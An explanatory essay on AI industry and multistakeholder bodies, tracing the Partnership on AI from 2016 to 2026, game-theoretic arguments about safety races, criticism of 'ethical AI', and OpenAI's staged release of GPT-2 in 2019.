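# Industry and multistakeholder bodies as a way to set AI safety norms, from the Partnership on AI to the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

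## What these bodies are and what they were expected to do

Industry and multistakeholder bodies for artificial intelligence (AI) are organisations in which AI developers, sometimes with charities, academics and other outsiders, discuss how to do research and release its results safely. Examples are the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies set up in 2016, and the Frontier Model Forum, which four AI developers set up in 2023. In late 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning another, a Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

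*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) describes the field of that name as the study of how humanity can best get through the transition to advanced AI systems. Many people in the field hoped that rivals who met regularly in such bodies would go beyond discussion and agree on shared rules about when to publish research and how to release models, and that they would follow those rules without a law requiring it.

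### Norms, bodies and frontier decisions

A norm is a shared expectation about conduct that organisations follow without being legally required to. Under a well-established norm in computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw in widely used software usually tells its maintainers and waits for a repair before making the flaw public. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether AI researchers needed something similar. Dafoe, writing about states, described a norm as a rough mutual understanding of which observable acts are unacceptable and which sanctions follow them. The acts need to be observable because nobody can hold a rival to an expectation about hidden conduct.

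A practice such as testing a model before release for the help it could give to hackers is law if a legislature requires it and a court can punish a developer for skipping it. A technical standard specifies how to run the test and report the result, precisely enough for someone else to check the work. Using the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract says otherwise. A company may also promise the test in its own policy, which it writes and can change on its own. The practice becomes a norm once developers expect it of one another and a developer that skips it loses some reputation or trust. A company policy can help to start a norm, and a standard can make one more exact, but similar policies at several companies are weak evidence of a norm because the companies may have reached them separately and may drop them separately.

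In a multistakeholder body, such as the Partnership on AI, companies share membership or governance with civil society groups, academics or others. In an industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum, the members and funders are companies in one industry. The outside members of a multistakeholder body can object when a rule favors the companies too much, but companies in an industry body may find it easier to share details they would never show a critic.

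A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. A model at the frontier in 2019 was far behind it a few years later. A frontier decision is a developer's choice to train, pause, release, restrict or withhold such a model. These choices have the largest consequences for safety and revenue, which makes norms about them the hardest to maintain.

### The expected chain of effects

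For these bodies to work as hoped, five things had to happen in order. Staff from rival developers would meet and discover that they shared a worry, such as models that write convincing fraudulent emails. They would agree on a practice, such as giving outside testers each new model four weeks before its public release. Each company would then write the practice into its own release process. Each could see whether the others complied, because the testers would publish dated reports or an auditor would check. Finally, each would keep to the practice even when a rival was about to launch and customers were waiting.

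Most of the difficulty arises in that final week. A company that follows a practice when doing so requires no sacrifice may only be doing what already suited it, and outsiders cannot distinguish this from commitment to the practice.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence: Forecasting, Prevention, and Mitigation", a report by 26 authors that grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, called for a wider range of people to join the discussion, including civil society, national security experts and businesses that use AI. It also called for multistakeholder dialogues on the risks in particular domains. A note listed the Partnership on AI among several efforts to which technical experts had already contributed a good deal. On publication, Brundage and colleagues mostly asked questions. They asked whether researchers in sensitive areas should assess a paper's risk before it appears,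 whether some results should go only to trusted organisations, and whether a developer could sell the use of a model from its own servers without handing over the technical details. They thought that limiting the spread of code would fail if used alone, partly because some people would not comply and partly because capable adversaries could steal the code.

They also had in mind the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, where biologists discussed recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms. The meeting promoted a moratorium on certain experiments and led to research into containment, alongside a regulatory framework. Leading scientists in the field played key roles. This precedent offers some hope that experts can restrain their own work, but little evidence that companies will do so when their revenue depends on releasing products first.

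Brundage's (2019) doctoral dissertation listed publication norms and the need for coordination among the distinctive challenges of governing AI. Dafoe's research agenda covered agreement and compliance, mainly between states. International cooperation, he wrote, often begins with norms, moves on to weak treaties among a few parties, and ends in institutions. He thought an international agency that set safety standards was almost certainly feasible and worth pursuing, because it would give everyone a shared understanding of what counts as compliance. Stronger versions would verify compliance and authorise sanctions, enforce the rules directly, or take control of the dangerous technology itself. As for company forums, he proposed research into why some private self-governance schemes have succeeded and others have failed.

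### Why rivals need help to cooperate

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by three OpenAI researchers (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), gave the fullest account of the underlying problem. It argued that competition could push AI companies to spend less on safety than they would like. It used "responsible development" to mean testing systems for safety and security, studying their social effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon a project that fails.

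In most industries, customers, courts and regulators penalize companies for carelessness. The paper gives several reasons to think this pressure is weaker in AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and its developer often cannot measure this well either. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. Regulators need detailed technical knowledge that they may lack, and companies can avoid their rules by moving to another country.

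A race makes the problem worse. If one developer cuts its testing to go faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's falls, so the others cut testing too. They finish in roughly the order they would have anyway, but with riskier products. Economists call this a collective action problem, because all would gain if all held back, yet each expects to do better by going ahead. Drug companies also care about speed, and one explanation for why their safety standards haven't collapsed in the same way is that regulation, liability and market pressure have already raised the minimum level of safety.

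Askell and colleagues named five conditions that make cooperation easier:

- high trust, meaning confidence that the others will cooperate;
- shared upside, a large gain when everyone cooperates;
- low exposure, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone;
- low advantage, a small gain for a company that exploits the others' restraint;
- shared downside, a bad result for everyone when nobody cooperates.

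Close competition makes the problem worse, because a small head start is then worth more. Trust can keep growing or keep shrinking, since a company that sees others trusting it has more reason to trust them. OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2018, when it said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. This was one company's policy, and its effect on others depended on whether they believed it.

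The argument assumes that moving first brings at least a moderate advantage, which its authors admit is a weakness. Latecomers can learn from the leader's mistakes and research, and some business scholars think they often do better. If that were true in AI, speed would be worth less and there would be less pressure to compromise on safety. The authors presented their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases.

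Agreements between competitors don't always benefit the public. A price war is a collective action problem too, and customers benefit when the companies fail to solve it. Askell and colleagues compare unsafe AI to pollution, which harms outsiders. In their version of cooperation, rivals still compete on research and products but hold to a common minimum on safety.

### A worked example with two developers

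Askell and colleagues set out the choice in a table that uses letters for the payoffs. The table below uses illustrative numbers instead, not data from real companies. Two developers, A and B, each have a model ready and must choose whether to delay it for more safety work or release it now. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
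| A releases | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

If B delays, A gets 10 by releasing and 8 by delaying. If B releases, A gets 4 by releasing and 2 by delaying. A does better by releasing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both release and get 4 each, although they would each have gotten 8 if both had delayed.

A does better to release however much it trusts B to delay. Let p be the probability A assigns to B delaying. For A, delaying is then worth 8p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 6p, and releasing is worth 10p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 6p. Releasing is worth 2 more at every value of p, even when A is certain that B will delay. A forum that built only trust would therefore change nothing in a single round.

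Now suppose that a developer faces a penalty if it releases while the other delays. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability that it is imposed, so a penalty of 4 imposed half the time has an expected value of 2. This lowers the lone releaser's payoff from 10 to 8, which is just enough that neither developer gains by breaking a joint delay. If the expected penalty is above 2, a developer does worse by breaking the delay.

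Joint release also remains stable, because a developer that expects its rival to release gets 4 by releasing and only 2 by delaying. A's choice now depends on how much it trusts B to delay. If the expected penalty is 4, delaying is better for A only if it thinks the chance that B will delay is above one half. If the expected penalty is 3, A must think that chance is above two thirds.

Repetition can do the work of a penalty. Suppose the developers face the same choice again and again, and one breach ends cooperation for good, so that both release in every later round. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a developer gives to the next round's payoff relative to this one's. A breach gains 2 now (10 instead of 8) and loses 4 in each later round (4 instead of 8). Delay therefore holds if

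4δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means δ ≥ 1/3.

That figure is not demanding, since a developer that values the next round half as much as this one would keep to the agreement. Askell and colleagues likewise thought that single-round examples make the prospects for cooperation look too bleak.

The required δ is harder to reach if breaches are detected late or the race might end soon. If a breach takes one extra round to come to light, the cheat collects 10 twice, and δ must be at least about 0.58. The discount factor also has to include the chance that there will be a next round. A patient developer might value the next round at 0.9 of this one, but if it thinks the race has only a one-in-three chance of continuing, its effective δ is 0.3 and it releases. Askell and colleagues raise the same worry in a footnote, saying that very rapid progress could make AI development resemble a game played only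 once.

### What a forum could change

Askell and colleagues did not apply their conditions to any particular AI forum, but the example makes it fairly straightforward to do so. A forum can raise p, the estimated probability that the rival will delay, by letting companies explain their plans and make commitments in front of one another. It can also raise the chance of catching a breach, through common reporting, shared tests or audits. Better detection looks like the most useful thing a forum can offer, since it increases the expected penalty and shortens the time a company can profit from cheating.

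A forum can also impose part of the penalty by expelling a member or criticising it in public, though the strength of that threat depends on how valuable membership is. Askell and colleagues write that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants on the industry's behalf, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme. They say one likely reason is that the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator, which can monitor the institute's programme and impose real sanctions.

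The 8 for joint delay might rise if members pooled safety research and got more from the waiting time. The 2 for delaying alone might rise if the agreed delay were short, so that a company lost little if its rival launched anyway. These bodies can do little to change the 10, because customers and investors determine what being first is worth, and antitrust law limits what competitors may agree about launches. They can also do little about the discount factor, because membership will not make a company patient if it is short of cash or convinced that the next model decides everything.

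The two-developer table also leaves out companies that never joined the forum. Such a company can release a model while the members wait, and the threat of losing membership doesn't apply to it.

Real cooperation is also less clear-cut than in the table. Askell and colleagues point out that it comes in degrees, that a company can fall short without meaning to, and that when an agreement is vague, it is hard to tell whether someone has broken it. Almost any developer can claim to have kept a promise to "test thoroughly before release". Dafoe had a similar worry about agreements between states. He thought AI was poorly suited to them in several respects, including the difficulty of agreeing on terms and of checking compliance. He was more hopeful that states would want to cooperate if they came to see unrestrained racing as a threat to their existence.

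### Four tests of influence

A body can be busy for years without altering anyone's conduct, and companies can change their conduct for reasons that have nothing to do with it. Four tests separate the possibilities, each harder to pass than the one before:

1. The body convened discussion. Meetings, working groups and reports are evidence of this.
2. Companies cited its text in their own policies or announcements.
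3. A company adopted the practice and credited the body.
4. A decision came out differently because of the body.

A company's citation of a body's guidance is weak evidence of influence, because the company's own staff may have helped write the guidance, or it may describe what the company was already doing. It is better evidence if the company credits the body with influencing a decision, but the company still gains by looking cooperative. The fourth test requires some sign of what the company would otherwise have done, such as an earlier plan that changed after the body's advice, or an account from someone who took part in the decision.

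The tests can also miss influence. Dafoe (2020), in the essay *AI Governance*, guessed that about 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research lies outside the written results, in the expertise, contacts and credibility that are in place when someone, perhaps a chief executive, has to decide. He was not writing about company forums, but a forum might work in the same way, through a telephone call between two people who met at one of its workshops. Such effects would leave little trace, but a claim that they changed a frontier decision still needs evidence about that decision. In the example, this would be evidence of a round in which release was worth 10 and the developer, because of the forum, chose the option worth 8.

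## 2016–2020: How the Partnership on AI was built, and who left it

The Partnership on AI began with scientists at Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, who spent part of 2016 discussing whether their companies should set up a non-profit, according to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016). They announced it on 28 September at IBM's Watson headquarters in New York. Its founders were Ralf Herbrich of Amazon, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Francesca Rossi of IBM, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought two years earlier. Suleyman's *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016) described a forum for open discussion that would also develop best practices on hard ethical questions.

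Each of the five companies would hold one seat on a ten-member board, and people from universities and non-profits would fill the rest. In *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, Parloff (2016) thought the companies were also trying to calm public fears about AI.

The founders said the Partnership did not intend to lobby governments. But Horvitz told Xconomy in *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016) that the Partnership's research might help regulators see where rules for AI were appropriate. The founders also promised to publish the group's work and details of its discussions and meetings. Four years later the Partnership published its members' names, but VentureBeat reported that it rarely disclosed which members had contributed to a given policy paper.

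Apple joined as a sixth founding company on 27 January 2017. The founders had invited it from the start and it had at first declined, according to Business Insider's *Apple has confirmed it is joining the Partnership on AI*, although the Partnership's own account was that Apple had been collaborating since before the launch. On the same day the Partnership named six independent board members, whom MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017) listed with their affiliations:

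- Dario Amodei, of OpenAI
- Subbarao Kambhampati, of Arizona State University and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence
- Deirdre Mulligan, of the University of California, Berkeley
- Carol Rose, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU)
- Eric Sears, of the MacArthur Foundation
- Jason Furman, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics

All twelve had equal votes. The Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* dates the organisation's change into a multistakeholder body to these six appointments. The six were independent of the founding companies, but one of them, Amodei, worked for another AI developer. Outside groups then began to join as members, including the research institute Data & Society in 2017. By 2020, more than half of the roughly 100 members were non-profit, civic or human rights organisations.

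### What a company agreed to by joining

Members of the Partnership on AI "believe in and endeavor to uphold" the eight tenets in its *Tenets*. They pledge to seek benefits for as many people as possible, listen to the public, support open research on the ethics of AI, and build a culture of cooperation among AI scientists. The passage closest to safety commits them to work on AI that is robust, reliable and trustworthy and that "operates within secure constraints". Another passage opposes uses of AI that would violate human rights.

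A company also needed the board to approve its application and had to make an annual contribution. It made no legally binding promise, as The Verge (2018) noted. Dafoe argues that a norm needs observable acts, and the tenets name almost none. A developer could test a model for a week or a year before releasing it and claim to be upholding the tenets either way.

The six founding companies paid for the Partnership's early years with multi-year grants. Foundations including MacArthur, Ford, Knight and Sloan later added money. The Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* explains that the organisation treats its main corporate funding as general support, so that no company can pay for a particular programme. The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits, and Google and DeepMind share a seat. Directors approve the overall research strategy but do not decide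 what a project concludes, a rule meant to protect findings that go against the founders' profits. These safeguards stop a company from buying a conclusion, but a company that dislikes the conclusions can still leave and withdraw its funding.

Members held a kick-off meeting in Berlin in October 2017. According to Heer (2018), a working group member, that meeting and later surveys of members led to three working groups, on labour and the economy, fair and accountable AI, and safety-critical AI. Together the groups involved more than 150 people, according to the Partnership on AI's *Working Group Charters*. The Partnership also built up a small staff under its executive director, Terah Lyons, who hired heads of partnerships, research and operations during 2018.

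The Partnership on AI's safety-critical group first met on 24 May 2018, at Microsoft in San Francisco. Its co-chairs were Ashish Kapoor of Microsoft and Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Eckersley became the Partnership's research director that September. The group's charter, *Safety-Critical AI*, covered who decides what counts as safe, how to measure whether a system is safe, and what role training and certification should play. ItIncluded urgent problems in medicine, transport and computer security, as well as the longer-term need to keep more capable systems predictable. The group's work could include best practices, datasets, benchmarks and contests, but the charter did not commit any company to using them. The Partnership's separate work on publication norms followed a 2019 dinner with OpenAI and led to a white paper in 2021.

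The Partnership could therefore gather people and write guidance, and its board controlled who could join. But its tenets and governance page include no way to check what members did with the guidance. They don't provide for audits, reports on planned releases, or penalties for members that ignore a tenet. In the two-developer example, this leaves the expected penalty for a breach close to zero, apart from any embarrassment other members might cause.

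### The report on risk assessment in criminal justice

In April 2019 the Partnership published a report on the statistical tools that American courts use to help decide whom to hold in jail before trial. VentureBeat called it one of the organisation's first public and declarative actions. The tools convert facts about a defendant, such as a criminal record and questionnaire answers, into a score that predicts, for example, whether the person will miss a court date. Many then sort people into ten bands of risk.

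California's Senate Bill 10, which abolished money bail and required courts to use algorithmic risk assessment tools, prompted the Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*. Partnership staff wrote the report with suggestions or text from around 30 to 40 member organisations, according to its overview. The report lists ten requirements that jurisdictions should address before going further with the tools, and concludes that existing tools largely fail to meet them.

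An overwhelming majority of the experts the Partnership consulted agreed that the tools were not ready to help decide on detention without an individual hearing. They saw problems in the data, the statistical models and the lack of auditing, and thought developers often built the tools to answer the wrong question. They disagreed on whether a better tool could ever justify detaining someone on a score alone. *Peter Eckersley's homepage* also describes consensus on the requirements but none on whether courts should ever use such systems.

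The report's most pointed advice was that legislatures should, wherever they could, ask whether a tool improves on other possible reforms to the justice system. People in the Partnership's discussions widely preferred this harder question to the one a vendor would naturally ask, which is whether the tool predicts better than a judge. A tool that beats an overworked judge might still do worse than a cheaper reform that involves no software. The Partnership accepted that comparing tools with judges has its uses, particularly for officials whom the law requires to buy a tool.

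This was a substantive position, and it was awkward for states that had already passed laws requiring the tools. It was much less awkward for the Partnership's corporate members, because none of the major firms among them sold tools for pretrial decisions. No company had to sign the report either, because the Partnership attached a statement that it was not the official view of any member. Even Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that had helped to introduce pretrial risk assessments, agreed with the report's principles within days, in *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019).

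The report's effect on policy is hard to find. California's law was on hold before the report appeared, because the bail bonds industry had funded a referendum to repeal it. In 2020 the federal Bureau of Prisons used algorithms to choose prisoners for early release during the pandemic, which raised some of the same concerns as using them for pretrial detention.

### Ochigame's charge

As a graduate student, Rodrigo Ochigame saw part of this work from inside a member organisation, the MIT Media Lab, where he spent 14 months in the AI ethics group of its then director, Joichi Ito. In *The Invention of "Ethical AI"*, an essay published in The Intercept on 20 December 2019, Ochigame argued that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legally enforceable limits on controversial products.

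According to the essay, companies can accept no regulation or mild rules that require technical adjustments, such as tests for bias. Large companies may even prefer mild rules because they can afford the staff to comply. But companies resist laws that ban a product. Voluntary principles and fairness tools shift attention from bans to technical adjustments, and the academics and charities who join in make the result look legitimate.

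Ochigame's main evidence about the Partnership came from its work on Senate Bill 10. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a joint statement to the Judicial Council of California, writing that there was "room to impact this legislation". Ochigame and three colleagues objected that the draft treated the tools as a technical problem that better data could solve. Their research had led them to oppose the tools altogether. They urged Ito to leave the Partnership, and one of them wrote that no non-profit had any power there. Ito complained to a financier that "they water down stuff we try to say", but the lab stayed.

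The Partnership has long said that it is not a lobbying organisation and aims to be a resource for policymakers. Its executive director told a US House committee much the same in April 2018. Commenting on a bill is compatible with that position, and Ochigame accepted that the work might not meet the legal definition of lobbying. Still, it went somewhat beyond what a reader of the 2016 announcement would have expected.

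In response to the criticism, the staff also added to the final statement that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a risk score alone without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a meek concession, easy to make because the large member companies had no pretrial tools to sell. But that fact also counts against part of the charge, since it gave those companies little reason to weaken the statement. The essay doesn't name any company that asked for softer wording, and a body that needs agreement from dozens of members will tend to produce cautious text anyway.

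Non-profits did have power under the formal rules, contrary to the claim that they had none. The ACLU's Carol Rose had the same vote as Apple or Microsoft. But directors did not decide what a project concluded, and equal seats are weaker protection if the non-profits also depend on company money. Ochigame noted that Data & Society had started with a grant from Microsoft.

### Two departures in 2020

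The search company Baidu became the Partnership's first Chinese member in October 2018. Lyons told CNN (2018) that this was an important step towards a truly global partnership. By 18 June 2020 Baidu had left. Lyons told Wired that Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to return in 2021, as reported in Slashdot's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020). In a statement printed by IndiaAI, Baidu described talks about renewing its membership.

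Press reports plausibly linked Baidu's exit to tensions between the United States and China, though neither Baidu nor the Partnership gave that as the reason. Baidu was the Partnership's only Chinese company, so its exit ended any chance of extending a norm to Chinese developers through membership.

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned on 13 October 2020 after about a year as a member. Its letter complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". Access Now had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, which it had concluded the Partnership was unlikely to support.

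The disagreement over a ban is weak evidence about the Partnership's influence, because an organisation with such firm positions was always likely to be unhappy in a body that works by consensus. The complaint about company conduct is more serious. Lyons replied through VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She said corporate members had already made some incremental choices because of the Partnership. As examples, she said that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a deepfake detection contest it oversaw, and that its work on fairness had influenced how certain companies handled the problem internally. She declined to name the participants in the fairness work.

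Entering a contest does not restrict a company's own products. The fairness work might be better evidence because it concerns what companies did internally, but the companies are unnamed, so outsiders cannot check the claim. The claim also fails the third test of influence, which requires a company to credit the body, because the credit came from the Partnership itself.

Facial recognition tested the Partnership's independence more than pretrial risk scores had, because its members disagreed about the technology and some of them sold it. Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known vendors, while the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also members, had led or supported bans. The Partnership published educational material on facial recognition in 2020 but took no position on whether anyone should use it. Lyons said it chose case by case where it could have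 the most impact. That June, during mass protests in the United States, Amazon and Microsoft temporarily stopped selling facial recognition to police. VentureBeat did not credit the Partnership with either decision, and Lyons did not include them among her examples. Two topics are a small sample, but the Partnership took a position only on the one where its large corporate members had little to lose.

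### The Partnership in 2026

Lyons left in January 2021, and Rebecca Finlay took over, first in an acting role and later as chief executive. New bylaws then opened the board's company seats to firms other than the founders, and the organisation planned to expand the board to 18 members, according to its announcement *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*. The rule balancing companies and non-profits stayed. Apple's director of AI research later became chair, with a Meta research executive as vice chair.

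The Partnership grew despite the departures, from over 80 members in 2019 to about 140 partners listed in its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). The list includes OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, but not Anthropic or Baidu. Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch, which were all members in 2020, are also missing. Organisations drop memberships for many reasons, so their absence is not by itself a sign of protest, but it does mean several likely critics of the companies are no longer in the Partnership.

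Companies supplied 53 per cent of the Partnership's revenue in 2025 and philanthropy 47 per cent. In 2024 it took in $9.0 million, about 40 per cent more than in 2023, and spent $8.4 million, according to tax data in Grantable's *Partnership on Ai to Benefit People and Society*. In May 2026 it received another $500,000 from Humanity AI, a philanthropic fund, as the Partnership on AI (2026) announced.

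Much of the Partnership on AI's work in 2025 concerned the use of AI and its effects on people, including synthetic media, the treatment of workers, demographic data, public participation in AI design, and the adoption of AI by large organisations. Its work most closely related to frontier models was a progress report on how developers document the effects of their models after release, and a contribution to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

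## 2019: The staged release of GPT-2 and the Partnership's part in it

In 2019 the Partnership on AI began working on publication norms, which cover what researchers disclose about their work, when, and to whom. OpenAI had already made a much-disputed decision about what to release. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a user's sentence or two for a page in mostly coherent English. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model but withheld the full version.

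GPT-2 produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had rated well. OpenAI made four versions, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts). In its early announcements, OpenAI gave the three smaller counts as 117, 345 and 762 million, so older accounts use those figures.

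In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people could use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, or mass-produce spam and phishing messages. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It thought AI researchers would eventually have to deal with publication norms in some areas, and hoped to give them a case to debate. The decision was consistent with OpenAI's charter, which had predicted a year earlier that safety and security concerns would reduce what OpenAI published.

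Ideas from earlier research on AI governance reached this decision through individual people. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, wrote that the lead author of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Miles Brundage, now worked at OpenAI and had been heavily involved. That report had raised the question a year earlier of whether researchers should assess a paper's risks before publishing it. OpenAI also thanked eleven people, including Allan Dafoe, for comments on drafts of its announcement, which did not mention the Partnership on AI.

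### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced a fuller plan. Under staged release, it would publish the four versions from smallest to largest, with time between them to study their effects. It would also share the larger versions privately with partners who were studying the risks.

| 2019 | Version released | Published with it | Versions still withheld |
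|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Paper and code for generating text | 355 million, 774 million, 1.5 billion |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, part of the training data, a simple detection method | 774 million, 1.5 billion |
| August | 774 million | Technical report and a model legal agreement for sharing models | 1.5 billion |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's output | None |

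In February OpenAI had also withheld the training code and the dataset. In May it published sample outputs so that outsiders could study the larger models without having access to them. It provided about 250,000 samples for each combination of model and settings, enough for a researcher to look for biases or train a detector.

OpenAI said it thought the 355-million-parameter version was safe enough to publish partly because coherent text was harder to produce with it than with the largest version, and because many others could already train a similar model. It also considered demand for beneficial uses, evidence of misuse so far, and advice from experts. It did not explain how much weight it gave each factor.

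OpenAI released the largest version on 5 November (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*, 2019). By then other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI said it had kept to its original schedule anyway, to give the community one complete example of a staged release to learn from.

### The dinner in March

In early March, a few weeks after the announcement, the Partnership and OpenAI hosted a dinner for members of the AI community. The guests discussed whether organisations could review AI research for possible harms before publishing it. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, a summary by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley that the Partnership published on 2 April, says that the decision to withhold GPT-2 inspired the dinner.

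They did this through a simulation in which groups acted as the review panel of an imaginary technology company that had made a breakthrough with possible malicious uses. Some groups had a system that generated video, some had one that found software vulnerabilities automatically, and others had models that could hold a conversation or understand a text. Each group had to decide whether to publish a package containing a paper, code, training data and a trained model. One of the Partnership's working groups later ran the same exercise.

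The participants doubted that a single company could keep a result from spreading permanently, since other laboratories were probably close behind. They thought it more realistic to treat a refusal to publish as a delay of months or years, and to ask what anyone could do with that time. In computer security, a software maker can use the delay to repair a flaw before its discoverer makes it public, but fake video has no single maker who can repair it. Several people also worried about leaks, which can force a company to publish before it is ready. Many thought that researchers should consider misuse when they choose a project, because changing course is easier then than after the work is finished.

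The dinner did not produce an agreed rule. In a survey of 20 researchers afterwards, some thought openness was still the best norm in almost all cases, some thought a review before publication could be useful, and some preferred sharing within trusted groups. They agreed that if the field restricted publication, all organisations should use the same norms rather than design their own. Leibowicz and colleagues called the sample unscientific.

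That one point of agreement fits the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described, since a laboratory that withholds its work alone loses credit to rivals that publish. But the agreement was only that restrictions, if adopted, should be uniform. Someone who thinks openness is nearly always best can accept this and still oppose every proposed restriction.

### What OpenAI measured

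*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman and colleagues, 2019) contains OpenAI's main evidence about the model's effects. OpenAI published it with the August release and updated it in November. Four outside institutions studied the models under agreements with the company. Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at its use by extremists, the University of Oregon examined its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how easily its output could be detected after retraining on specialised text.

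At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain gave GPT-2 the opening sentences of a New York Times story about North Korea and had it write the rest. They then asked people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, how credible the result was. The first stage, on 24 July 2019, had 125 people for each version of the story, according to the appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020).

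In August OpenAI reported that 72 per cent of one group found GPT-2 articles credible, while 83 per cent of another found real articles credible. If each group had about 125 people, the 11-point gap has a margin of error of around 10 points either way, so the true difference could be very small or about twice as large. A person had also picked some of the GPT-2 samples, to imitate how a disinformation team would work. The 72 per cent therefore reflects GPT-2 with human help, and the model alone would probably have done worse.

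For the November decision OpenAI relied on credibility scores out of 10:

| Version | Credibility score |
|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last step added only 0.19 points, which OpenAI said made it more inclined to release the largest model. Comparing each model with the one already published is a reasonable way to judge how much extra harm one more release would do, but a developer that always reasons this way can get from a harmless model to a harmful one in small steps. The score rose by 0.84 points from the 355-million version to the largest. OpenAI did not name a score in its announcements that would have stopped a release, so it's hard to know what result would have changed its mind. In the August announcement releasing the 774-million version, it had written that the findings on credibility made it more cautious about releasing language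 models.

Detection was the weakest part of the defence. In August OpenAI estimated that automatic detectors were reaching accuracies in the low to mid 90s per cent, but that a detector in real use would probably need 99.9 per cent or more. The detector it published in November caught about 95 per cent of text from the largest model. To see why that is not enough, suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a machine, and the detector is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds. It catches 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 posts by real people, so about five of every six flagged posts are human. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, fewer than one in ten flagged posts would be human.

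OpenAI found that text from larger models was harder to classify, and expected the problem to get worse. It accepted that publishing the detector would help people evade it. It advised combining detection with human judgment and with metadata, such as information about the account that posted the text.

Researchers at Middlebury's centre on terrorism and extremism retrained GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist Islamist and anarchist material, and the resulting models could produce propaganda for each ideology. Detectors performed poorly on this text, though the researchers thought the detectors could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The work showed that misuse was possible, but not that any extremist group was doing it or would find it worthwhile.

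OpenAI monitored public online forums for actual misuse. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse after the February announcement, but the discussion had died down by May, and those involved seemed to know little about machine learning. By November OpenAI had seen some discussion of spam and phishing but no working code and no actual cases. It said it could not be aware of every threat. A government with a disinformation programme would be unlikely to discuss it on a public forum, so the monitoring is mostly evidence about amateurs.

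The evidence supports OpenAI's judgment that, by November, releasing the largest model would probably add little harm. Nobody could measure whether the nine months of waiting prevented any harm, because nobody could observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

### Who else held back, and who did not

On 6 June 2019 Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had replicated the largest version of GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), Leahy wrote that he had spent 600 to 800 euros of his own money and about 200 hours on the project. The expensive part, the computing power for training, came free from a Google programme for researchers, whose staff usually granted his requests.

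Leahy also published a long essay on why he disagreed with OpenAI, and asked readers to change his mind. OpenAI contacted him almost immediately. Three of its staff, Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, talked with him for about an hour and told him more about the possible dangers and their internal debate. He was still not convinced. He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, and that conversation changed his mind. On 13 June Leahy announced that he would keep the model private.

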